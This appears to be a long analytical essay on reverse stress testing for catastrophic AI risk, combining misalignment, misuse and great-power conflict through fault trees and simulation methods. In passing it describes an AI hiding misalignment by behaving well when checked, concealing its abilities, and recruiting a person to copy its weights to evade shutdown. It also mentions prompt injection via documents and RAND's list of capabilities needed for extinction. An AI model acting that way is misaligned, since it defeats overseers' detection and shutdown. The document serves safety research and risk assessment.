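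The last threshold is irreversible loss for humanity as a whole, such as extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI systems or to the few people who command them. This outcome matters most, but testers can measure almost nothing about it directly because it has never happened. They can only list the conditions it would require, such as no country keeping the means to recover, and judge how far the world is from each.

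A search for dangerous combinations would probably work best with the middle threshold. One serious flaw in one model could be enough to cross the first, so the search would return mostly single faults. With the third, there would be too little to check the results against. The first could still provide an early warning, but not a reliable one, because a developer's evidence of safety could be wrong and might still look convincing until a catastrophe happened.

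### The thresholds developers use now

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports that twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Nine set capability thresholds, each describing something dangerous a model can do. At OpenAI, for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also has signatories define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

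Crossing a capability threshold is more like setting off an alarm than failing in any of the three senses above. OpenAI can still release a model at the "High" level if its safeguards reduce the risk enough. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this kind of threshold from a second kind, which developers use to decide whether a model with dangerous capabilities is acceptable with safeguards in place. The second kind is close to the point at which a developer can no longer show that its system is safe. Developers mostly express it in words, such as OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so an outsider would struggle to tell when a company had crossed it.

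Some developers already work backwards from a disaster, as banks do in a reverse stress test. Google DeepMind identifies the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then sets its threshold at the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow one. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and considers whether its model would "uniquely enable" any of them.

However, the companies generally do this one danger at a time. OpenAI writes a separate threat model for each category it tracks, including biology and cybersecurity. A model could fall just short of the thresholds in both and still help one group start an outbreak and attack the hospitals treating the victims. Banks that tested each type of risk in a separate unit before 2008 had a similar gap. METR's list of the threats that the twelve frameworks cover ranges from weapons and cyberattacks to loss of control, but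 does not include conflict.

Some frameworks also let companies loosen their safeguards in response to competitors. OpenAI can adjust its requirements if another company releases a similarly capable system without comparable protections, but it must confirm that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and must disclose the change publicly. Other developers, including Meta and Microsoft, judge a model by what it adds to the tools already available.

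The Frontier Model Forum warns that this second approach could lead to "risk creep". If each of ten successive models makes a serious attack 10% more likely than the one before, no single release looks alarming, but by the end the chance is 2.6 times as high. A reverse stress test needs a fixed threshold, because otherwise the definition of failure shifts as the danger grows. Anthropic's policy in 2025 measured a model's initial risk against a fixed baseline from 2023, but the company has since replaced it.

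### Why nothing plays the part of capital

A bank can express its distance from failure as a single number because its capital can absorb any kind of loss. Sriram Nagaraj of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve Board argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) that AI has no equivalent of capital. Their paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. It concerns AI agents, systems that take actions such as moving money or running code.

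They give three reasons:

- **Harms lack a common unit.** A euro lost on a mortgage equals a euro lost on a bond. In one session an agent might leak customers' passwords, pay the wrong person and break a regulation, and there is no defensible way to convert these into one total.
- **Safeguards are not interchangeable.** A bank can use the same capital against any loss, but a company cannot use spare human reviewers in place of missing backups. The value of a safeguard also changes as a company adds more of it. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, human review at first reduced the loss in a one-in-100 session by about $4,056 per unit, but near the limit of its usefulness by only $589.
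- **Some harm cannot be undone.** A later profit can make good an earlier loss of money, but no reserve can retrieve stolen data.

This argument doesn't rule out failure thresholds. Nagaraj and Lee set separate limits for financial loss, leaked data and broken rules, plus a cap on the probability of an irreversible event, and reject any design that exceeds any of them. The UK's register similarly sets separate limits for deaths and financial cost. But a list of limits doesn't give a single measure of distance from failure, so AI has no equivalent of a fall of 300 basis points. It also handles combined harm badly. A disaster that killed 900 people and cost £9 billion would fall short of both British limits, though most people would consider it worse than one that killed 1,001 and cost very little.

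### What carries over from banking

Nagaraj and Lee's table shows which parts of bank risk management they think transfer to AI agents. These are nine of its 16 rows, in plainer words.

| In banking | Counterpart for AI agents | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of models | Register of agents, ranked by autonomy, reversibility and reach | Yes |
| Separate builders, risk staff and auditors | The same | Yes |
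| Independent challenge of models | Independent attempts to break the system | Partial |
| Ongoing monitoring | Records of agents' behaviour and of changes to the underlying model | Partial |
| Expected-loss formula | Expected-harm formula | Structural |
| Scenario design | A set of possible attackers, limited by cost | Reframed |
| Reverse stress testing | Working back from a rate of catastrophes | Amplified |
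| Diversification | Pooling many agents | Fails |
| Capital | Containment, meaning safeguards such as review and limited access | No |

Management practices transfer most easily, because a company can keep a register of its agents much as a bank keeps a register of its models. Independent challenge transfers only in part, because attackers adapt to whatever the testers find, and a system that detects a test may behave better than it would in use.

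Nagaraj and Lee adapt the expected-loss formula from the earlier mortgage example, replacing the default rate, the share lost and the amount lent with the chance of a harmful action, its severity and the agent's reach. As with mortgages, multiplying the averages of the three factors gives too low a figure if they rise together. This can happen with an agent because one successful attack can make it act harmfully, suppress detection and widen its access. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true average is $1,775.

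Nagaraj and Lee mark reverse stress testing as "Amplified" because it is most useful when analysts cannot list the dangerous scenarios in advance, which they take to be the normal situation with AI agents. In their example, human review reduces the chance of an irreversible bad payment to about 6.6 in 10,000 sessions, so a company that runs a million sessions a year should expect about 660 such payments. If the company instead starts from a failure threshold of one a year, the chance has to be about 660 times lower than review can achieve. They conclude that the company must make the action impossible, for example by never giving the agent permission to send irreversible payments.

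The paper claims to prove mathematically that nothing can substitute for prevention, but the proof assumes that review cannot stop an irreversible action. The paper acknowledges that the result is weaker if review sometimes can. Under the worst attack the paper allows, irreversible payments alone cause an average loss of about $148,000 in the worst 1% of sessions, against a limit of $2,500. By that figure, review would be enough if it stopped more than about 98.3% of the payments. Prevention is still necessary in the paper's simulation because review there stops only 90% of the harmful actions it examines.

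All of these numbers are illustrative, and the "catastrophe" in the simulation is a payment, typically of $80,000. The case for reverse testing doesn't depend on the numbers, but the paper provides no evidence about country-scale disasters.

### Does the argument rule out insurance?

Liability insurance is a buffer in the same sense as bank capital, although the three reasons, taken literally, seem to rule out any financial buffer. It lets a company that has harmed people compensate them without going bankrupt. It doesn't undo the harm, but neither does bank capital. If borrowers lose their homes in a recession, the bank's capital lets it go on paying its depositors and does nothing for the borrowers. The lack of a natural common unit doesn't stop courts and insurers from putting a rough price on injuries and leaked data.

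The simulation by Nagaraj and Lee supports this reading, because they calculate a dollar buffer for recoverable financial losses, much as a bank would. Their argument is therefore strong against letting a developer hold money instead of making its system safe, but much weaker against using insurance to compensate victims. Insurance could also pay for some prevention if insurers charged less to companies with better security.

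Insurance becomes less dependable as the harm grows. Insurers rely on most of their customers not having a disaster in the same year, but many agents run on the same model and could fail together. In the simulation, a single agent needs a buffer of $2,245. A group of 256 independent agents needs $153 each, but if they share a model they need $782 each, about five times as much. A flaw in a widely used model could cause so many claims at once that the insurer failed too, a danger seen among banks' specialist insurers in 2008. A government could back the insurers, but perhaps not if the same disaster had overwhelmed the country. Compensation would be meaningless if humanity suffered an irreversible loss.

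### The attacker's cost

Once testers have a threshold, they need to decide which scenarios beyond it deserve attention. Banks have decades of data on unemployment, house prices and loan losses, from which they can calculate measures of plausibility such as Mahalanobis distance. AI developers have records of incidents but no record of a catastrophe. Even a long record could mislead them, because attackers, unlike recessions, change their methods when defenders learn to stop the old ones.

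Nagaraj and Lee propose to replace statistical likelihood with a measure of the effort, skill and risk of detection that a scenario would involve for the attacker. The defender decides how high a level to prepare for, considers every attack up to that level, and chooses safeguards that would withstand all of them. Nagaraj and Lee suggest estimating the levels from the experience of red teams, groups that attack a system on its owner's behalf.

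Suppose a red team needs 50 hours of skilled work to get past a model's refusals, 20 hours to plant a hidden instruction in documents that an agent reads, and 10,000 hours to steal the model's weights. A defender who prepares for attackers with 1,000 hours must consider the first two together, at 70 hours, but need not consider the theft. The red team can repeat the exercise whenever the model changes. It should also test the attacks in combination, because they may take far fewer hours than the sum if one makes another easier.

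This approach suits combined scenarios well, but Nagaraj and Lee apply it inconsistently. They test one design against several attacks and find that a moderate push on every weakness at once leaves harm at 1.5 to 2.3 times each of the limits. They call this coordinated campaign the realistic and cost-effective threat. But they leave it out when they calculate how much containment a system needs, because they assume it costs more than the defender's cut-off. The resulting containment protects against each weakness separately but may not withstand the combination. They had no measured costs to test this assumption, and they describe estimating them as an unsolved problem.

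The attacker's cost measures how easily someone could bring about a scenario, which is a usable meaning of "plausible", but not how often anyone will try. Many terrible acts are easy to commit but rare, because almost nobody wants to commit them.

Hidden misalignment doesn't fit the method well. If a system acquired the wrong aims in training, no outside attacker spent resources to cause this. Testers could treat the system itself as the attacker, but they would not know its aims or what risks it would take, and a system that concealed its abilities would make an attack seem to need more resources than it did.

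A political crisis doesn't fit either, because governments rarely start wars to defeat a company's safeguards. But a state at war may put far more effort into stealing a model and care much less about getting caught, so testers could represent conflict by raising the cut-off. If the state in the example were prepared to spend 20,000 hours, the theft of the weights would become a plausible scenario.

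Judging the plausibility of a scenario that combines the three dangers would then require a cost for the misuse, a judgement about the misalignment and an estimate of the chance of war. These three have no common unit, which is the same problem Nagaraj and Lee found with harms.

### Stories first, estimates second

An alternative is to ask specialists to put a probability on everything. In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues propose that one group write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and another, made up of insurance underwriters, estimate how likely each story is and how much it would cost. The organiser publishes the story and the updated estimates, and the process repeats. They aim to correct the habit of treating the worst event on record as the worst that could happen.

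Their model for this is a US government exercise on terrorism insurance. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. Insurers must estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. They can do this for an attack that has never happened because they know what they have insured nearby. But insurers mainly have to estimate losses, not the probability of the attack, so the exercise is a precedent for only the easier half of the proposal.

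Carpenter and colleagues argue mathematically that an analyst who doesn't speculate will underestimate the danger. Suppose the underwriters judge that a scenario would happen once in 500 years and cost $100 billion, an expected loss of $200 million a year. An analyst who notices only a quarter of this danger would put it at $50 million:

gap = (0.25 − 1) × $200 million = −$150 million

However, the gap measures the analyst's distance from the underwriters, not from the truth. If the event's true frequency is once in 50,000 years, the expected loss is $2 million a year and the careless analyst is closer. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the estimates can't be checked against reality, and they add an error term to allow for this. They assume that the errors average zero, which is doubtful if all the underwriters have read the same frightening story.

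They also hope that underwriters will be sceptical of exaggerated stories, so they want to keep the two groups separate. Separating them seems sensible, but the formal argument for it assumes that underwriters make smaller errors when the imagined disaster is larger. The opposite is at least as likely, since underwriters have the least experience of the largest losses.

The detail in the stories also makes it hard to judge how plausible they are. An insurer needs an exact location to estimate the damage from a bomb, but the chance of a bomb at that location on a particular morning is close to zero. The useful probability is that of the whole class of similar attacks, and the underwriters would have to agree on what belongs to it. People tend to find a detailed story more believable, although every added detail makes it less likely.

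The basic model adds up losses from separate kinds of catastrophe, as banks once added market risk and credit risk. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that real risks can be correlated and can trigger one another, and believe they could extend the model to cover this. It would be simpler to write scenarios that combine several dangers and have the underwriters assess each scenario as a whole.

The procedure would become a reverse stress test if the writers started from a failure threshold, such as a country losing the ability to contain the harm, and wrote only stories that reach it. Carpenter and colleagues already want stories with at least one step where a different action would have prevented the disaster. If the writers checked every condition in this way and dropped those that made no difference, they would be left with a minimal fatal combination.

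Carpenter and colleagues warn that malicious people could learn from published stories, and that a misaligned AI system might avoid the actions its overseers had imagined and choose others. They suggest keeping some stories private, though this would make the work harder to share and check. Bank supervisors have a milder version of this problem when banks can predict the supervisors' scenarios.

### If plausibility is only opinion

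One objection to these methods is that they make plausibility a matter of opinion. No one can check an underwriter's estimate that an AI catastrophe will happen once in 500 years, and a government that trusts a confidently stated number may spend money on the wrong danger. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers' estimates of extreme risk are mostly qualitative, and that the numerical ones often come from experts rather than historical data.

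Even with their data, banks need judgement, because the estimated chance of an extreme shock depends heavily on the distribution the analyst assumes. But banks can at least test their models against ordinary recessions, while AI testers have no comparable check for a catastrophe.

A reverse stress test can be useful without exact probabilities, because its main task is to rank the combinations that cross the threshold. Part of that ranking requires no judgment about probabilities. For example, if stolen weights and a cyberattack are enough to cause a disaster, that combination is at least as likely as the same two events plus a war, because it happens whenever all three do. A minimal fatal combination therefore always ranks at least as high as any larger one that contains it.

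For the rest, rough estimates may be enough if the differences are large. Suppose experts put one combination at one in 10 and another at one in 10,000. Even if the first estimate is ten times too high and the second ten times too low, the first combination is still ten times as likely. If the estimates were one in 10 and one in 30, errors of that size could easily reverse the order, so testers should treat the combinations as equally plausible.

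However, experts would have to rank whole combinations instead of separate conditions. Two unrelated events with a 20% chance each will both happen 4% of the time, while two events with a 10% chance each will both happen 10% of the time if one always leads to the other. Ranking the events separately would therefore put the pairs in the wrong order. This matters for AI because a crisis between rival states makes shortened safety testing more likely. Experts could account for such links by estimating how likely the second event is once the first has happened.

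A ranking still cannot show whether the most plausible combination has a chance of one in 10 or one in a million, so it cannot settle how much a government should spend on prevention, though it can help decide what to fund first. It also covers only the combinations that somebody has thought of, and experts who share the same assumptions may all rank them in the same wrong order. Asking several groups to rank the combinations independently would expose some of these errors, but only where the groups disagreed.

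## How could the search for fatal combinations be carried out for AI?

A list of combinations written from memory will mostly contain dangers that people already worry about. Engineers who assess nuclear power stations and spacecraft often start instead from a possible accident. They ask which safeguards would have to fail for it to happen, then what could make each one fail, and draw the answers as a branching diagram called a fault tree.

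Adapted to AI, the procedure would have six steps:

1. Fix the failure threshold.
2. List the barriers, meaning the safeguards that could each keep an incident below that threshold.
3. For each barrier, list the conditions that would disable it.
4. Find every set of conditions that disables all the barriers, and drop any condition that the set doesn't need. This leaves the minimal fatal combinations.
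5. Rank the combinations by plausibility.
6. Look for the barrier whose repair removes the most combinations, or the most plausible ones.

A computer can do the combining and counting, but people have to supply the barriers and conditions, so most of the mistakes will probably come from that step.

### Three barriers and five conditions

Suppose the threshold is the point at which a country can no longer contain the harm from an AI system. An incident begins when a system starts to do serious damage, either because it has the wrong aims or because someone is misusing it. Three barriers could keep the incident below the threshold:

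- Detection: somebody notices the danger while it is still small. Hidden misalignment disables this barrier because the system behaves well whenever anyone is checking. Hasty testing disables it too.
- Shutdown: engineers switch the system off. They cannot do so if thieves are running a stolen copy of the model, or if hospitals, banks and power companies all depend on one model and would stop working without it.
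- Joint international response: governments share what they know and act together. A great-power crisis disables this barrier because the governments no longer trust one another.

The chances in this example are invented. On the day the incident begins, the chance of hidden misalignment is 0.05, hasty testing 0.30, a stolen model 0.10, dependence on one model 0.20, and a great-power crisis 0.10.

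The harm gets out of control only if all three barriers fail. Each condition disables one barrier, so no single condition is fatal, and neither is any of the ten possible pairs. A fatal combination needs one condition from each barrier, which gives 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 fatal triples. If the conditions are independent, the total chance is

detection fails = 1 − (0.95 × 0.70) = 0.335

shutdown fails = 1 − (0.90 × 0.80) = 0.28

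all three fail = 0.335 × 0.28 × 0.10 = 0.94%

This is the chance that one incident becomes a catastrophe. The chance for a whole year would also depend on the number of incidents.

The conditions are unlikely to be independent. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that competition can lead companies or countries to accept larger risks to stay ahead. A hostile state may also try harder to steal a model during a crisis. Suppose a crisis raises the chance of hasty testing to 0.60 and the chance of theft to 0.30. The chance that detection fails during a crisis is then 0.62, and the chance that shutdown fails is 0.44, so the combined chance is 0.62 × 0.44 × 0.10, or 2.7%.

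The links also change the ranking.

| Fatal combination | Chance if independent | Chance if a crisis raises hasty testing and theft |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty testing, dependence on one model, crisis | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Hasty testing, stolen model, crisis | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Hidden misalignment, dependence on one model, crisis | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Hidden misalignment, stolen model, crisis | 0.05% | 0.15% |

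Each column adds up to more than the total chance because several combinations can be present at once. Someone who treated the factors as independent would rank dependence on one model first, but a stolen model is the greater danger when a crisis makes theft more likely.

### Which repair removes the most?

The catastrophe happens only if all three barriers fail, so perfecting any one of them would prevent it. Real repairs are partial and usually address one condition at a time.

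| Repair | Fatal combinations left | Total chance if independent | Total chance if a crisis raises hasty testing and theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.94% | 2.7% |
| Prevent hidden misalignment | 2 | 0.84% | 2.6% |
| Prevent theft | 2 | 0.67% | 1.2% |
| End dependence on one model | 2 | 0.34% | 1.9% |
| Prevent hasty testing | 2 | 0.14% | 0.22% |
| Make the joint response work in a crisis | 0 | 0% | 0% |

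Although four of the repairs remove two combinations each, preventing hasty testing is worth far more than the other three because hasty testing is the most common way for detection to fail.

The crisis appears in every fatal combination in the table only because the map gives the joint response one way to fail. The table therefore isn't enough reason for governments to put everything into a response that works in a crisis. Suppose the testers add a second way to fail, that governments never agreed who would do what, and give it a chance of 0.10. There are now eight fatal triples, and the crisis appears in four. If all the conditions are independent, the total chance is 1.8%, and a response that works in a crisis would only bring it back to 0.94%. Testers should therefore look equally hard for ways to disable each barrier before they trust the answer.

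A missing link can do as much damage as a missing condition. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, point out that a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it copy its own weights to another computer. The developer could then shut down the original without stopping the copy. In the example, hidden misalignment would disable shutdown as well as detection, and misalignment plus a crisis would be a fatal pair. If the conditions are otherwise independent, the total is

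0.10 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.28) = 1.3%

The two triples that contain the pair are no longer minimal, so three minimal combinations remain. The pair has a 0.5% chance of occurring, slightly less than the 0.6% for the triple of hasty testing, dependence on one model and a crisis. So a fatal pair can be less likely than a fatal triple that doesn't include it. Preventing hasty testing also becomes less valuable, because it now leaves a 0.5% chance of a fatal combination instead of 0.14%.

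Shah and colleagues expect that defences designed for misuse alone or misalignment alone will still help when the two occur together. They leave defences designed for combinations to future work.

### Filling in the map

Researchers have already mapped some of the dangers of AI. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) diagrams the main routes by which an AI much more intelligent than humans might seize control. It argues that such a diagram can guide efforts to reduce the risk even without numbers. In 2023 Kyle Kilian and co-authors built a framework for mapping alternative AI futures and surveyed specialists on their likelihood and impact. The specialists were especially uncertain about a scenario with one powerful AI agent. Neither project set a failure threshold and then looked for the smallest combination that would cross it.

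More recent work supplies better material for the list of conditions. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws step-by-step paths from a hazard to a catastrophe for six risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- sudden loss of control
- gradual loss of control
- environmental damage
- geopolitical conflict

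Chin takes these risks one at a time, so testers would have to look for steps that appear in several risks or that make one another easier. Chin also warns that, in complicated and tightly connected systems, minor failures can interact to cause a disaster even when each part seems to work properly. Analysts using fault trees can miss this because they look for parts that have broken.

For such cases Chin recommends Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an engineering method for finding failures of control rather than broken parts. Analysts take each control action, such as an order to shut a system down, and ask what would happen if it never came, came too late, or came when it should not have. In the barrier example, analysts might find that a shutdown order works but arrives after the system has done the damage. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*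 (2025) applies this kind of analysis to AI.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest existing method to the whole procedure. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely each accident sequence is and how much harm it would do. It became prominent during the Apollo programme, and nuclear regulators now use it to find the sequences of events that could damage a reactor's core.

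Wisakanto and colleagues first divide the problem into four parts: what an AI system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which areas of life it could harm. Assessors go through these parts one by one and write scenarios. They can work forwards from an ability, or backwards from a harm to what made it possible. For example, they might start from the manipulation of a whole society and find that it requires detailed psychological modelling, which requires advanced reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour.

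The assessors then break each scenario into steps and multiply the chances:

P(harm) = P(the ability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

The assessors estimate each factor after the first on the assumption that the previous step has happened, so the calculation allows for links like the one between a crisis and hasty testing. They choose from broad bands, such as between 1 in 1 and 1 in 10, because nobody knows enough to give a precise figure. If their estimates differ widely, they compare their reasoning, and the final result uses the highest estimate that still seems reasonable. This guards against underestimating a danger, but it may exaggerate some dangers and distort the ranking.

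The method includes a grid in which assessors consider whether each pair of features could do more harm together than separately. In the barrier example, though, a search that stopped at pairs would find no fatal combination. Larger combinations are harder to find because there are too many to check one by one, so Wisakanto and colleagues suggest identifying them by collecting known and imagined threats. They give the example of a system with strong logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer network, which could plan attacks that it could not plan if it lacked any one of the three.

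The summary of results can also understate the total risk, because it gives the highest risk level among the scenarios, not the sum of their risks. If there were 100 fatal combinations, each with a 0.1% chance, and no two could happen together, the total chance would be 10%, but the highest single figure would be 0.1%. A separate table gives the number of scenarios in each band, so a careful reader could notice the problem.

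There is little evidence yet of what the method finds in practice. Wisakanto and colleagues published it as a spreadsheet that was still in its first user tests. Specialists from other high-risk fields reviewed it and particularly liked that it breaks scenarios into steps and works in both directions. They also wanted exercises to train assessors' judgement before an assessment begins, which seems necessary because the results depend so much on that judgement.

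### Learning from thousands of simulated failures

Scenario discovery, which Bryant and Lempert described in 2010, uses a computer model instead of a hand-drawn map. Analysts simulate a plan under hundreds or thousands of different sets of assumptions and mark each case in which the plan misses its goal. A program then looks for a few conditions that the failures share.

Lempert (2012), in *Scenarios that illuminate vulnerabilities and robust responses*, describes a test of a water agency's long-term plan in Southern California. The agency had planned for much more recycling and groundwater use without considering climate change. Analysts from RAND, a research institute, simulated the plan in 200 possible futures up to 2030, varying six uncertain factors. They found that the plan was at serious risk of shortages only if three things happened together:

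- rain and snow fell by at least 10%
- the agency's ability to capture rain as groundwater dropped by at least 3%
- the recycling programme missed its goals

This is the kind of fatal combination that the barrier procedure is meant to find, and the analysts did not have to guess it in advance. They also worked out that the agency should invest in using water more efficiently if the chance of the combination was above 25%. Managers can therefore act without an exact probability, as long as they know whether it is above or below 25%. The best estimate was 30%, too close to the threshold to settle whether to invest, so the analysts helped the agency develop plans that it could adjust as conditions became clearer.

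A second example shows what a short description of failures can lose. Analysts used an economic model to see which energy technologies would have to improve to keep the cost of limiting climate change low. Three levels of progress for nuclear power and two for each of seven other technologies gave 3 × 2⁷ = 384 cases. The analysts counted the expensive cases as failures and judged each description of them by its density, the share of the cases it describes that are failures, and its coverage, the share of all failures it includes.

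| Technologies that make too little progress | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon capture | 40% | 100% |
| Carbon capture and transport | 65% | 81% |
| Carbon capture, transport and buildings | 94% | 58% |

Carbon capture lagged in every expensive case, but most of the cases in which it lagged were still affordable. When all three lagged, the cost was nearly always high, but two in five of the expensive cases occurred without all three lagging.

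The same trade-off applies to the barrier example. Each of the five conditions can be present or absent, which gives 32 states, and nine of these are fatal. "A crisis" has a density of 56% and a coverage of 100%. "A crisis, hasty testing and dependence on one model" has a density of 100% because it is a fatal combination, but its coverage is only 44%, so an official who saw only this triple would miss five of the nine fatal states.

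Scenario discovery needs a model that can calculate what happens in each case. The water agency had a working model of its supplies, but nobody has a comparable model of how governments would respond to an AI incident, so for now the method would suit only parts of the problem. Testers could, for instance, simulate how quickly an attack spreads through a network and how long engineers take to shut it down, and find out which combinations of delays allow the attack to succeed.

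### Searching for the likeliest path to failure

The barrier map ignores the order of events, although order can determine the outcome. If thieves steal a model a year before a crisis, governments have time to respond together, but they may not have time if the theft happens during one. Adaptive stress testing, a method from aviation, searches for whole sequences of events.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, software that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them how to avoid it. They defined failure as two aircraft coming dangerously close. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) gives the limits as 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. They then let a learning program control the random events in a flight simulator, such as errors in the sensors or in how pilots react. The program tries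 many sequences and gives each a score:

score = log p1 + log p2 + … if the aircraft come too close, and minus infinity if they do not

Here p1, p2 and so on are the probabilities of the events at each step. Adding their logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sequence with the highest score is the most likely one that ends in failure. Suppose one near-collision needs three small pilot errors with a chance of 0.2 each, or 0.008 together, and another needs a single bizarre manoeuvre with a chance of 0.001. The program selects the three small errors because together they are eight times as likely. Someone looking for the worst single event would have chosen the manoeuvre.

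The program learns from each attempt, so it finds rare failures faster than random simulation. Even in the small barrier example, where the chance of failure is 0.94%, 100 random draws would include no failure 39% of the time. Lee and colleagues gave the near-collisions they found to the developers of ACAS X, which later became an international standard. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) reports that the method found more failures than random simulation and another standard search technique, and that those failures were more severe and more likely.

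Researchers have since extended the method to self-driving cars and large language models, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025). A natural next step would be to put an AI agent in a simulated company and let the search program decide which messages reach it, when staff are absent and which alarms fail. This could reveal how several ordinary lapses combine to prevent both detection and shutdown. The weakness would be the probability estimates, because there is nothing like aviation's flight records for attackers or for systems that hide their aims.

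### The number of combinations

Testers can check every combination of five conditions by hand, but 30 conditions give 435 pairs, 4,060 triples, 27,405 sets of four and more than a billion combinations in all. If the order of events matters, each triple has six possible orders.

The barrier map greatly reduces the work. If the 30 conditions are divided equally among three barriers and each condition disables only its own barrier, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 minimal fatal triples. Every larger fatal combination contains one of these, so testers need not search further. A thousand is still too many for a government to discuss, but a computer can rank them and calculate which repair would most reduce the total chance of a fatal combination.

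Testers can also learn from pairs that are not fatal if they record how many barriers remain. In the original barrier example, eight of the ten pairs leave only one of the three barriers working. A tester who recorded only "not fatal" for each pair would miss how close most of them are to being fatal.

A large combination of conditions can be much more likely than it seems if one event could cause several of them. Four independent conditions with a chance of 10% each will all be present only 0.01% of the time. But if one of them is a crisis that raises the chance of each of the other three to 60%, all four will be present 2.2% of the time, more than 200 times as often. Testers should therefore check for such an event before discarding a large combination as too unlikely.

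### A search can find a weakness but cannot rule one out

Lee and colleagues distinguish two ways of checking a system. Formal verification examines every possible state of a mathematical model, so it can prove that the model never fails, but it becomes impractical for large systems. Search methods such as adaptive stress testing can handle much larger systems, but finding no failure does not prove that none exists.

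Even a complete check covers only what is in the model. Testers could check all 32 states of the first barrier map and prove that no pair is fatal, but the proof would not cover the link between misalignment and shutdown, which the map omits.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) estimates the chance that an AI system's next task will produce a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. It starts from the Good–Turing estimate, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 12 kinds of failure have each appeared once in 1,000 test sessions, the chance that the next session will show a new kind is about 1.2%. Many one-off failures suggest that other kinds remain unseen.

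If a developer keeps checking this estimate and stops as soon as it looks low, it may be low only by chance. Li and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit that remains valid no matter when the developer stops. On records of real sessions with coding agents, their limit was tighter than those from simpler methods.

The method works because a developer can run many independent sessions that resemble ordinary use. It could help show whether a particular detection test is thorough enough, but it can't be used for great-power crises, because nobody can sample a thousand of them. It also measures how often a new failure will appear, not how harmful it will be, so a remaining 0.1% chance could mean a deleted file or a catastrophe.

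The people who build the map are also limited by what they can imagine. Lempert cites a US government commission that reviewed 20 scenario studies of national security before the attacks of September 2001 and found that all of them extended current concerns and left out surprises. In another review of 22 scenario studies, none of those that used simulation models considered surprise. One explanation he cites is that scenario writers want their stories to be consistent, so they reject events that seem paradoxical or impossible. A barrier map could have the same flaw if the testers left out conditions that didn't fit their idea of how a crisis unfolds.

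AI poses a difficulty that bridges and reactors do not, because an update, or a new tool for an agent, may create another way to disable a barrier, and the system itself may find one that its developers did not anticipate. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing a modern AI system to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it is running. Testers would have to repeat the search after each major change. A version of Lee and colleagues' method could reduce this work, because testers would search only for failures that occur in the new system and not in the old one. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with the software it was due to replace. For AI, testers could use it to identify what an update had made worse, but they would miss any weakness that both versions share.

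## Which combinations of misalignment, misuse and conflict stand out?

In 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the research institute RAND worked backwards by hand from human extinction to what an AI system would need to cause it.

### Working back from extinction

Vermeer summarised his team's report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team examined whether an AI system could kill everyone, without considering whether it would want to. They did not count the collapse of society as failure if some people survived.

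RAND researchers began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They tried to disprove it by three routes. Their conclusions differed by route, and some are quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025).

| Route | Could it cause extinction? | Main obstacle |
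|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way found | Some people would survive even if all 12,000 or so warheads were launched |
| Engineered pathogens | Cannot be ruled out | Isolated communities would have to be reached too |
| Extreme warming from manufactured gases | Yes, though AI's part in it is unclear | Production on an industrial scale would have to stay hidden |

In every case, the AI system would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. The team concluded that extinction is implausible unless someone or something intends it, and that even then the obstacles are large. Vermeer opposes halting AI development and recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving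 pandemic surveillance.

Misuse or misalignment could supply the aim of causing extinction, and hidden misalignment could keep that aim concealed. A state at war might give AI the necessary control by connecting it to weapons. But none of the three dangers would let machines keep running without people to repair them and maintain the power supply. By RAND's reasoning, then, even all three together could not cause extinction until robots can do that work.

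The team mostly examined the routes to extinction one at a time, though they accepted that a capable enemy might combine them. A pandemic that killed 99.99% of 8 billion people would leave 800,000 survivors, far more than the few thousand that Vermeer thinks could eventually revive the species. A separate disaster that killed 99.9% would leave 8 million. If both happened, and the second killed 99.9% of the pandemic's survivors, only 800 people would be left.

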